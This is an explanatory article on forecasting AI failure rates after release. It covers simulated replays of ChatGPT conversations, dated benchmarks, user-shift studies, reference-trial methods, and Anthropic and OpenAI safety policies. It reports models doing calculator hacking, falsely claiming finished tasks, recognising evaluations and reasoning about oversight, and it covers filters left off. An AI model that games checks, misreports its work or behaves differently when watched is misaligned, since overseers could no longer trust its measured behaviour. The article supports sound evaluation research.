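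The published rates show that the two methods performed similarly. "No change" also had a median error of about 1.5-fold for GPT-5.4, and its worst error was about fivefold. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across all three releases (on a logarithmic scale), but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change".

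The simulation had a smaller error than a prediction of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Evaluators can't use this difference to decide when to trust the simulation, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. The comparison in the 11 categories also favours the simulation, because a prediction of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold there.

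The simulation more easily outperformed forecasts based on difficult prompts, doing better in 6 of 9 categories. Williams and colleagues made those forecasts by fitting the relationship between test scores and real rates for three earlier models. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000, while the simulation's forecast was 12.0 and the difficult-prompt forecast was 0.7. A test comparing the two methods gave p = 0.047, but the researchers do not count it as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

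They also corrected a copying error that had favoured the simulation. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" prediction look much worse than it was. Before these corrections, the comparison with "no change" had given p = 0.20. They published the whole sequence, so readers can see how much the result depended on a few categories.

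Simulated conversations can also reveal kinds of failure nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted no new misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and found none. That threshold depends on the search catching every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the evidence that it can comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

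### Changed conversations and imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because the openings changed or because the simulated system differed from the real one. After release, Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by running GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own conversations. In the notation above, this gives $\sum_h \tilde m(h) f_{T+F}(h)$, which combines the simulated system with the correct mix of openings. This figure differs from the original forecast because of the openings and from the actual rate because of the simulation.

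Suppose that in simulation a model fails on 0.4% of openings that need a web search and 0.1% of others. A quarter of the old openings and half of the new ones need a search, and in live use the model fails on 0.6% of the openings that need one.

| | Share needing a search | Failure rate on searches | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from old openings | 25% | 0.4% | 0.175% |
| Simulation with new openings | 50% | 0.4% | 0.25% |
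| Actual, after release | 50% | 0.6% | 0.35% |

The forecast is half the true rate. The changed mix accounts for a factor of about 1.43 and the imperfect simulation for a factor of 1.4. The two errors can also partly cancel. If searches had fallen to 10% of openings, the actual rate would have been 0.15%, and the forecast of 0.175% would have looked quite accurate.

For GPT-5.4, imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves real users, a problem they have since addressed. Web searches and other tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on things outside the conversation that keep changing.

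So the mix of openings was stable enough for moderately accurate forecasts over these few months, while consistency failed badly for some behaviours. This is encouraging for developers, because they can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But all four models belonged to one series, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

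Old conversations may also be less useful than recent ones. The researchers drew openings from a long period to allow for seasonal changes, but they now think the latest conversations might have worked better, because failure rates changed so much from week to week.

A steady bias in the simulation matters less if an evaluator compares one simulated rate with another. For hate content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, a factor of 1.76. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate of 17.8 by that factor gives 31.2, which is closer to the actual 39.0 than the direct forecast of 25.1. Doing the same for all nine disallowed-content categories with published figures would have cut the median error from about 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold. But it would have made some forecasts worse, and nine retrospective comparisons are too few to establish a rule.

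### Whether the simulation looks like a test

A forecast can also fail if the model recognizes the simulation and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which transcripts of its own conversations and tests were evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, and between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. Some of the mislabelled real conversations involved users informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

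The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or overseen.

| Share of cases | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasons that it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 61.9% to 76.0% |

On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. This is expected because simulated conversations start with real users' words, but it removes one of the main objections to carrying a test result into deployment. These measurements cover GPT-5.2, and a later model might detect smaller differences.

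Agents are harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If an unreleased model acted on live systems during the test, it could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A third model compared real and simulated versions of the final turn and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

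### Conversations and failures that the method misses

The simulation covers only the candidate's next reply, so it can't show how a user would respond or whether harm would build up over several turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The main results also cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and everyone who used the models through the API or Codex. A hospital that has built its own product on GPT-5.4 can't assume that its users resemble those in this sample.

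OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the imbalance. This would not help where positivity fails, for example if a failure arises only when people use a new feature.

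The same AI grader labels the replies from before and after release. If it misses a kind of deception in both sets, the forecast and the measured outcome will agree, but both will be wrong. The graders for several misaligned actions also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would become less reliable if that reasoning no longer showed the model's intentions.

### Forecasts for later models

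OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before other safeguards intervened. The card called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant.

By July the simulation had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold when the company replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. That figure excludes error from changes in what users ask, and it covers disallowed content but not tool-related behaviour such as calculator hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, OpenAI compared one simulation with another and predicted about the same overall rate of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5, but a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

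But OpenAI's improvements had changed the simulation so much since April that the company could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. To check a forecast later, a developer has to keep the old measurement procedure and run it again, even after building a better one. OpenAI promised to prioritize such comparisons.

OpenAI has also extended the method to agents. In September 2026 it reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison of two models within a simulation does not test whether the simulated rates match those in real use.

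### Forecasts from old public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection could be used instead. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and people who agreed to publication in return for free access. They used 100,000 of these as conversation openings to test how much less accurate the forecast is when the conversations are two or three years old and come from different users.

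Predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to check whether a rate had risen by half.

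In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. For six kinds of failure connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the average error was about 37 times as large as for other failures, though a few very bad forecasts can dominate such an average. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so the sample contained little that resembled long tasks with tools.

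GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on opening messages from the old WildChat collection and in real use, although no model had behaved that way when people wrote those messages. An old set of prompts can therefore reveal a new model's faults if people still ask for similar things.

### Scores on questions from different years

A benchmark can go out of date even when the model and its software stay the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated material, including news, patents, court cases and reports of software vulnerabilities. Six of the 19 were other models in the set with extended reasoning switched on. The researchers grouped each model's scores by the date of the material, then measured how well its scores on earlier periods predicted its score on the next one.

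Many benchmarks pool questions from different years into one average. Thomas and colleagues compared that average with the most recent score alone and with a forecast from Chronos-2, a model trained to continue sequences of numbers.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error for the next year | Average error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
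| Most recent score | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Using only the latest year's score cut the error by about a third, and Chronos-2 did only slightly better. Chronos-2 helped more with monthly forecasts, probably because one month's score is noisier than a year's.

The difference was larger in programming. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems, Thomas and colleagues found an average error of 15.5 points when they pooled all earlier months and 8.5 points when they used only the latest. Older problems may be easier partly because models saw them in training, which would make the pooled score too high. But using only the latest month still reduced the error by 39% when they limited the analysis to problems that appeared after each model's training data ended.

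This study tests whether a model's average score stays the same over time without adjustment for the kind of question. Consistency holds because the models and their settings stay fixed. The scores changed, and older scores generally predicted later ones less well. For example, GPT-5.6 models did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers, so no single correction for age would work for both.

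The scores alone can't show which assumption failed. Later collections may contain more questions of a difficult type, or questions of the same type may have become harder. In the first case, reweighting the old results by type would solve the problem, but the comparison doesn't include a forecast made that way. An evaluator who has recorded only the dates would do better to give recent questions more weight.

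Pooling earlier years can also lead someone to choose the wrong model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, the average of all earlier years favoured Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in each of 11 years, but Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Qwen had overtaken Llama, but the average still included the years when Llama was ahead.

However, a smaller forecasting error doesn't guarantee a better choice of model. In monthly data, the latest score predicted performance more accurately than the pooled average, but choosing by it found the best model less often. Much of its advantage in accuracy came from tracking monthly changes in how hard the questions were for every model, which doesn't help identify the best one.

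### Losing to a model trained on the right users

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, report a "73% average loss" when the users of a model change. This figure is the share of comparisons that one model lost to another, not a 73% fall in performance.

Researchers fine-tuned three small models on WildChat prompts from one period, group of users or place, then tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model's answers with those of a model whose training data included the target period, group or place, and used GPT-4o to judge which answer was better. The study covered 192 changes of period, group or place, with 100 prompts for each of the three models.

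| What changed | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The 73% is the average of the three loss rates, which differ widely. For changes over time, which matter most for reusing an old evaluation, the model with older training data lost about 54% of comparisons, excluding ties. That is close to the 50% expected if the two models were equally good.

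A model can lose 88% of its comparisons with a rival without having become worse. If its answers deserve 8 out of 10 on both old and new prompts, and the rival's answers to the new prompts deserve 8.5, the model could lose nearly every comparison on the new prompts. To measure a decline, researchers would have to score the same model on old and new prompts using the same scale.

The study compares two differently trained systems on the same prompts, so it doesn't test whether an earlier result still holds at a later time. It shows what a developer might gain by retraining on data from the new users. An evaluator can't correct an earlier score by subtracting 73%, or any of the three loss rates.

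Seegmiller and Preum measured the similarity between sets of prompts from a collection that spans only about a year, using a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96, while prompts from different periods averaged 0.54. In a small set of examples that they read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions. These results are evidence against assuming that the user mix stays the same, though a change in the prompts doesn't always change how often a model fails.

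Across the three kinds of comparison, the amount of change did not predict the loss rate well. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, scoring 0.61, yet the loss rate was twice as high. The study design may explain part of this difference. The rival had only a small advantage in the comparisons over time, because both models had trained on the earlier months, but in the comparisons between groups it had trained entirely on prompts from the group used in the test. Some heavy users also sent many prompts built from the same template, so the rival may have seen near-copies of the test prompts during training.

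## Reference trials and limits on the error

*TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for updating an old effect estimate when nobody has recorded what changed. The method uses a second trial, which researchers ran at both the earlier and the later date, to estimate how effects have changed. It is intended for online experiments, job programmes and drug trials, and the paper does not discuss AI evaluations.

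### A July estimate from a January trial

Suppose a firm finds in January that model A raises its staff's success rate on a task by 8 percentage points. By July the provider has replaced that version of A. The firm wants to know how much the old version would raise the success rate now, so it can judge the new one, but it can't test the old version again. In January it also tested model B, a small open-weight model, and kept a copy, so it can repeat that trial. The table gives invented success rates for two situations in which B's uplift falls from 5 points to 3.

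| | January | July, if tasks are harder | July, if free AI tools have spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58% | unknown | unknown |
| Model B | 55% | 33% | 59% |
| No model | 50% | 30% | 56% |

If A's uplift has shrunk in the same proportion as B's, it is now 8 × 3/5 = 4.8 points.

Parikh and colleagues call this strategy "replicated trials". It assumes separable temporal effects, which in the simplest case means

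$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t_1}(a,t_0)\mid X]=\theta_a(X)\,\Lambda(t_0,t_1)$$

Here a is the condition (A, B or no model), $t_0$ is the date when people get access and $t_1$ is the date when researchers measure the outcome. The factor θ depends only on the condition and the user, and Λ depends only on the dates. Each model's uplift is a difference between two such outcomes, so it is proportional to Λ. The ratio of B's two uplifts therefore shows how much Λ has changed, and the firm can apply that ratio to A's uplift.

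If tasks are harder, each July rate in the table is 0.6 times the January rate, which fits the formula. If free AI tools have spread, each July rate is 0.6 times the January rate plus 26 points, which does not fit the formula. But the 26 points cancel when the firm subtracts one rate from another, so the estimate for A is still right if A follows the same pattern.

The July estimate is less precise than the trials it is based on. If three separate trials each measured an uplift with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1 point, the July estimate would have a standard error of almost 2 points and a plausible range from 1.0 to 8.6 points. Each trial would need about 5,000 attempts at the task in each group to reach a standard error of 1 point when success rates are near 50%.

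The method also requires the trials to cover the same mix of users at both dates, unless the evaluator reweights them. Researchers must not choose when to run a trial based on the result they expect. AI developers could easily break that rule, because they have most reason to run an uplift trial when a new model looks unusually capable. If there are two separate influences, such as harder tasks and a new interface, the firm needs two reference comparisons that they affect differently, as well as A's own uplift on two past dates.

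### Repeating only one group

The firm could save money by repeating only the group without a model, which Parikh and colleagues call the "common arm" strategy (an arm is one of the groups in a trial). If tasks are harder, the group's success rate falls from 50% to 30%, which again gives a ratio of 0.6 and an estimate of 4.8 points. If free AI tools have also spread, the group's rate is 56%, so the ratio is 56/50 and the estimate is 9.0 points, almost twice what it should be. The 26 points added by the free tools no longer cancel, because the firm isn't subtracting one group's rate from another's.

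This strategy also requires Λ to depend only on when researchers measure the outcome, not on how long people have had access, so it assumes that effects neither wear off nor grow with practice. Data from people who never had a model can't show how its effect changes over six months of use. If every trial measures people after the same period of access, this change is equal at both dates and cancels.

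The success rate is attractive because it can be estimated more precisely than the uplift. With 5,000 attempts in each group, the standard error is about 2% of the July success rate of 30%, but almost a third of B's July uplift of 3 points.

Researchers can also use a shared arm to carry over a difference instead of a ratio. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two trials of psoriasis drugs. One compared etanercept with ustekinumab, and the other compared ustekinumab with a placebo. To compare etanercept with the placebo, a researcher could assume that similar patients would do equally well on the placebo in both trials, or could use the shared drug and assume only that the difference between ustekinumab and the placebo would be the same for similar patients. The second assumption is weaker because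 it allows outcomes on the placebo to differ between the trials.

The firm could judge A's replacement by comparing each version's lead over B. In January the old version beat B by 3 points. If the new version beats B by 4 points in July, its improvement over the old version depends on what the old version's lead would have been by then. If that lead would still have been 3 points, the new version is 1 point better. If it would have shrunk to 0.6 of its size, or 1.8 points, as separability implies, the new version is 2.2 points better. The firm has to decide which pattern is more plausible.

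### How wrong the estimate could be

No data from a single pair of dates can show whether effects are separable. Parikh and colleagues therefore offer a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how badly an assumption must fail to change the conclusion. Let $\tilde\gamma$ be the most by which any uplift, for either model at either date, departs from the separable pattern. The error in the July estimate is at most about

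$$\tilde\gamma\,(1+|\rho|)\left(1+\frac{|\tau_A|}{|\tau_B|}\right)=\tilde\gamma\times 1.6\times 2.6=4.16\,\tilde\gamma$$

where ρ is the ratio of 0.6 and $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the January uplifts of 8 and 5 points. The 4.16 is a sum over the four uplifts involved. A departure of 1 point in A's July uplift contributes 1 point of error, and one in A's January uplift contributes 0.6. For B, the contributions are 1.6 in July and 0.96 in January.

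If departures of about 1.15 points (4.8 / 4.16) are all in the same direction, the old version of A could therefore add nothing in July. Parikh and colleagues call such a figure the breakdown value.

The bound is an approximation that works best when departures are small compared with the uplifts. In this example, an exact calculation shows that departures would have to reach 1.5 points to erase the July uplift. The bound also understates how far the true uplift could exceed the estimate. With departures of 1.15 points, the true uplift could be about 11 points, which is 6.2 points above the estimate, while the bound is only 4.8.

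Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually a more serious mistake than overestimating it. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if uplift reaches 7 points. With departures of only about half a point, uplift could already have reached 7 when the estimate is 4.8.

The multiplier depends heavily on the choice of reference trial. If B's uplift had fallen from 1 point to 0.6, the ratio would be the same, but the multiplier would rise from 4.16 to 14.4. A reference trial with a large effect is better. Uplifts of 40 points in January and 24 in July would give a multiplier of 1.92, and about 200 attempts per group at each date would estimate the ratio more precisely than 5,000 per group did for B.

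### Why the two models have to be linked

Without an assumption linking A to B, the July data don't constrain A's uplift. It could be 4.8 points, zero or −20, and the firm's data would be the same. Parikh and colleagues prove this for the general case. Repeating B's trial with more people would only make the estimate of B's uplift more precise.

Assuming that A's results change gradually limits A's uplift to a range, but never gives a single answer. Suppose A's success rate was 58% in January and can move by at most 1 point a month. After six months it is between 52% and 64%. If free AI tools have spread and people without a model succeed 56% of the time, A's uplift is between −4 and 8 points. After a year the range would be 24 points wide instead of 12. In general, the width is twice the maximum monthly change multiplied by the number of months since the last trial of A, so a more recent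 trial gives a narrower range.

### Simulated trials

Parikh and colleagues tested both strategies on simulated trials with two treatments and a control group. The table gives the average error over 500 simulations of 2,400 participants each, using true effects calculated from the paper's settings.

| Simulated conditions | True later effect | Error, replicated trials | Error, shared control group |
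|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.77 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Effects wear off | 0.52 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Treatments change differently over time | 1.02 | +0.02 | −0.66 |

When all the assumptions held, estimates from the shared control group typically had about half the error of those from replicated trials. When effects wore off, the shared group's 95% ranges contained the true effect in 91% of simulations with 600 participants but only 83% with 4,800, because larger samples narrowed the ranges around a wrong value. When treatments changed in different ways, the ranges never contained the true effect.

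Replicated trials appear to hold up under every condition in the simulations, whose design made this result almost certain. The reference trials compared the same two treatments as the target trial, and one of them took place at the later date. An evaluator with such a trial could get the answer directly from it, as Parikh and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper.

The simulated data also included trials of the other treatment against the control group at both dates. If the evaluator had used those as the reference when the treatments changed differently, the formula would have given about −38 instead of 1.02. The earlier effect in that comparison was almost zero, so dividing by it produced an absurd ratio. A careful evaluator would have rejected it, but the method can fail this badly when the two comparisons don't change together.

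### Headline experiments

The test on real data used the archive of Upworthy, a website that ran 32,487 headline experiments between January 2013 and April 2015. In each experiment, Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story and counted how many clicked. Parikh and colleagues used the larger of the archive's two published parts and left out a period when a technical fault had spoiled the randomization. Because the wording differed in each experiment, they sorted the headlines by meaning into 50 groups and used each group as one treatment.

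They took only two experiments and estimated what the effect in each would have been in the other months of 2014. They compared each estimate with the average result of all that month's experiments comparing the same two groups of headlines.

| | February experiment | January experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original effect on click rate | +1.25 points | −0.82 points |
| Typical error, replicated trials | 0.27 points | 1.34 points |
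| Typical error, shared arms | 1.05 points | 0.81 points |
| Correlation with measured effects, replicated trials | 0.97 | −0.87 |
| Correlation with measured effects, shared arms | −0.12 | 0.26 |

The correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence for the method because the "replicated trials" estimates and the measured effects both used the past results of the same pair of headline groups. Neither experiment tested whether one comparison can predict another, as the firm needs it to when it uses B to learn about A.

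For the January experiment, the replicated-trials estimates tended to fall when the measured effect rose. Parikh and colleagues think this pair of headline groups changed over time in its own way. A simpler explanation may be that the ratio was calculated by dividing by a small number. The average effect across all the January experiments on that pair was only about −0.07 points, so a slight difference in how the two calculations averaged the data could have reversed the ratio's sign.

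The sensitivity analysis was more useful as a warning. For the February experiment, the breakdown value under replicated trials was 0.024 points, while click rates for a typical group of headlines changed by about 0.22 points from one month to the next, roughly nine times as much. The comparison is rough, because a change that scaled every headline's click rate equally would not violate separability. But it suggests that ordinary changes could have overturned the result.

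### Choosing between user characteristics and a reference trial

Forastiere and colleagues' approach relies on the evaluator having recorded every characteristic that matters, while a reference trial relies on both comparisons having changed in the same proportion, whatever the cause.

In the seats example, uplift rose from 16 to 29.5 points because newcomers took over more seats. If the reference model helps newcomers and experienced users equally, by 5 points, its uplift would be the same at both dates, and the firm would wrongly conclude that the target model's uplift was still 16 points. Reweighting gives the correct figure of 29.5 points. If instead the staff stay the same but free AI tools halve the uplift of every model, reweighting returns the January result unchanged, while the reference trial detects the fall.

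If both things happen, the firm can reweight the target trial and both reference trials to September's user mix, which gives 29.5 points for the target, and then multiply that by the reference ratio of 0.5 to get about 14.8. This still assumes that the free tools have reduced both models' uplift in the same proportion.

A reference trial can't replace a forecast, because the evaluator has to wait until the later date to run it.

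Conditions shared by everyone can matter more than individual characteristics. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015) studied 166 replications of a natural experiment on how the sexes of a family's children affect fertility and work, using censuses from around the world going back to 1960. Variables describing the wider setting reduced prediction errors more than those describing individuals. This evidence comes from a single subject far from AI, but it gives reason to doubt that a detailed record of users is enough to carry a result to a later population. Shared conditions are also hard to adjust for, because everyone tested on the same date experiences the same ones. With results from two past dates, an evaluator can fit at most a straight line relating those results to a condition such as the spread of free AI tools.

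### Small repeated evaluations for AI

For AI, the most practical reference is probably an open-weight model with saved weights, tools and instructions. A commercial model may change without notice, and the ratio would then mix changes in the world with changes in the model. The reference trial estimates what January's version of model A would do in July, so it can't measure how much an upgrade has improved A.

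The reference trial should use the same task as the target trial, because the theory links the effects of different treatments on the same outcome. This is a problem for expensive studies such as Active Site's laboratory trial. If a developer repeated a short written exercise every quarter and used it to update the laboratory result, they would have to make the further assumption that uplift changes over time by the same proportion in both. Researchers could check this assumption only by repeating the laboratory trial at least once.

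This costs less with benchmarks, since no people take part. Suppose a saved model solves 60% of January's new programming problems and 45% of July's. We would then expect a withdrawn model that solved 80% in January to solve 60% in July, the same proportional drop. This applies the shared-arm strategy to a level. It can predict impossible scores near the ends of the scale. If the saved model had instead improved from 50% to 60% because July's problems were easier, the predicted July score for a model that scored 90% in January would be 108%.

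Several references are better than one because their estimates can be compared. If a third model's uplift fell only from 10 points to 9, the estimate for A based on that model would be 7.2 points instead of 4.8. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, at least one model's uplift has not changed in the same proportion as the others'. Agreement is less informative, since the references could share a pattern that A does not follow.

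### Comparing control groups

An evaluator with outcomes from two dates can also test transportability directly. Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, developed a two-step check using randomized trials of job training begun between 1982 and 1985 in San Diego, Baltimore, Virginia and Arkansas. They first predicted the control group's outcomes in one place from the outcomes of similar people in the other places' control groups. No control group had access to training, so a wrong prediction pointed to differences between the people or the local economies. They then did the same for trainees. If the prediction worked for the control group but failed for trainees, the programmes probably differed.

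The accuracy of the predictions depended on whether the women had worked in the previous year. In San Diego, the prediction of first-year earnings for controls who had worked was off by \$181, or about 5% of that group's average earnings. For controls who had not worked, it was off by \$285, or 28%. Predictions for trainees were about as accurate as those for controls. Predictions were usually more accurate when they used data from several places. When Arkansas was the only source, for example, the \$181 error rose to \$1,278.

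If the data are noisy, a prediction can pass the check despite a large error. The \$181 error was not statistically significant, but its standard error was about \$300. Training had raised this group's first-year earnings by only about \$290, so the check could easily have missed an error as large as the effect the researchers wanted to predict.

The choice of adjustments can also affect whether a prediction looks accurate. In Virginia, the predicted earnings of trainees who had worked were off by \$78 after Hotz and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics and past earnings. When they also adjusted for local economic conditions, the error rose to \$907 and became statistically significant, while the prediction for controls remained accurate. Because only the trainee prediction failed, the two-step comparison would suggest that Virginia's programme differed from the others. But the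 economic adjustment used data from only three other places, so it may have caused the error.

The firm in the seats example could run the first step in September by testing a new control group. Based on the January results, it would expect 34% to succeed without the model. With 100 people in the new group, it would notice only a difference of more than about 9 points from that figure. Even if exactly 34% succeeded, the firm would not know whether the model still helps as much as before, because nobody in that group used it. The provider might have changed the model, or users might have found better ways to prompt it. To check that, the firm would also have to test people with the model, and randomly assigning people to the two groups would make this a new uplift trial.

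Failing the check doesn't always rule out reusing an old result either, because the uplift can still hold when the levels have changed. Ung and colleagues note that researchers who carry over only a difference don't need the control groups to match.

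## When developers and regulators require a new evaluation

Large AI developers have written voluntary policies that partly specify when an old evaluation result must be checked against new data. These policies also helped shape rules on advanced AI in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

### Anthropic's triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the catastrophic risks from all of Anthropic's publicly released models. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in an earlier report.

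Two events require an analysis sooner. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any model whose main catastrophic risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, either through misaligned behaviour or by automating AI research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

The rule for changes to safeguards is weaker and does not necessarily require a new test. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

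None of these rules requires Anthropic to rerun its tests. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results. Anthropic may also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Some reuse is unavoidable because nobody could repeat a study like Active Site's laboratory trial for every report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also uses evidence from earlier models. It argues that experience with the company's previous models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Consistency alone would not justify carrying a result from one system to another in this way. The argument also draws on how Anthropic trained the current models and on an assessment of their behaviour.

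### From tests on a schedule to reports on a schedule

Anthropic's earlier rules were more mechanical. The first version, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements made after training. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. The current policy no longer has a compute trigger.

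Anthropic lengthened the interval because the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late and using the extra time to get better performance out of the model. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

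Anthropic thought it unlikely that these omissions had led it to substantially underestimate the model's capabilities. They still matter to anyone who reuses the results, because a rushed test can make a model look less capable than it is, and adjusting the results later for the user mix would not fix that error.

### OpenAI's response to signs of a new capability

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how early evidence can lead to new tests without any deadline. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra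 met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets without needing human direction at every stage. The threshold therefore concerns what the model could do with such tools and access, even if a particular product doesn't provide them.

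Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was already revising this framework. Anyone who relies on an OpenAI evaluation should note which version of the framework applied at the time, since a later version could set a different threshold for the same result.

### Which changes the triggers catch

Anthropic's triggers respond to some failures of the causal conditions much better than to others.

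| What has changed | What makes Anthropic look again | Condition in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A new model is far more capable | A separate analysis when it is released | Consistency |
| A safeguard is different | An account, usually in a later Risk Report | Consistency |
| The user mix has shifted | Nothing before the next Risk Report | A stable user mix |
| Attackers have new methods | Continuing red teaming, rewards for reported flaws, and threat intelligence | Temporal transportability |
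| The model recognizes more tests | No separate trigger | Carrying results from test to deployment |

Anthropic says in the policy that it offers no guarantee on the last two rows, which cover attackers who keep adapting and models that may increasingly detect and manipulate tests. The August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Repeating a test on schedule would not solve this problem.

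Anthropic has dealt more directly with the problem that the comparison condition changes over time. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a rare specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world where people have access only to the best AI models of 2023. Using that baseline keeps the measured effect from shrinking just because rival models have improved, but the result won't show how much the latest model adds to what people can already get elsewhere.

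A rule that requires a new evaluation when safeguards change works only if someone notices the change. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for bioweapons requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Finding the problem required checking whether the filters were running, because retesting the model's capabilities would not have exposed a fault in the system around it.

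### A browsing tool and twice as many users

Suppose a chat model has a million users in January, and 10 in every 100,000 of them get harmful help each month. The developer adds a browsing tool without changing the weights, and the user base then doubles. The table adds one change at a time, using invented figures.

| | Users | Harmed cases per 100,000 users | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|---|
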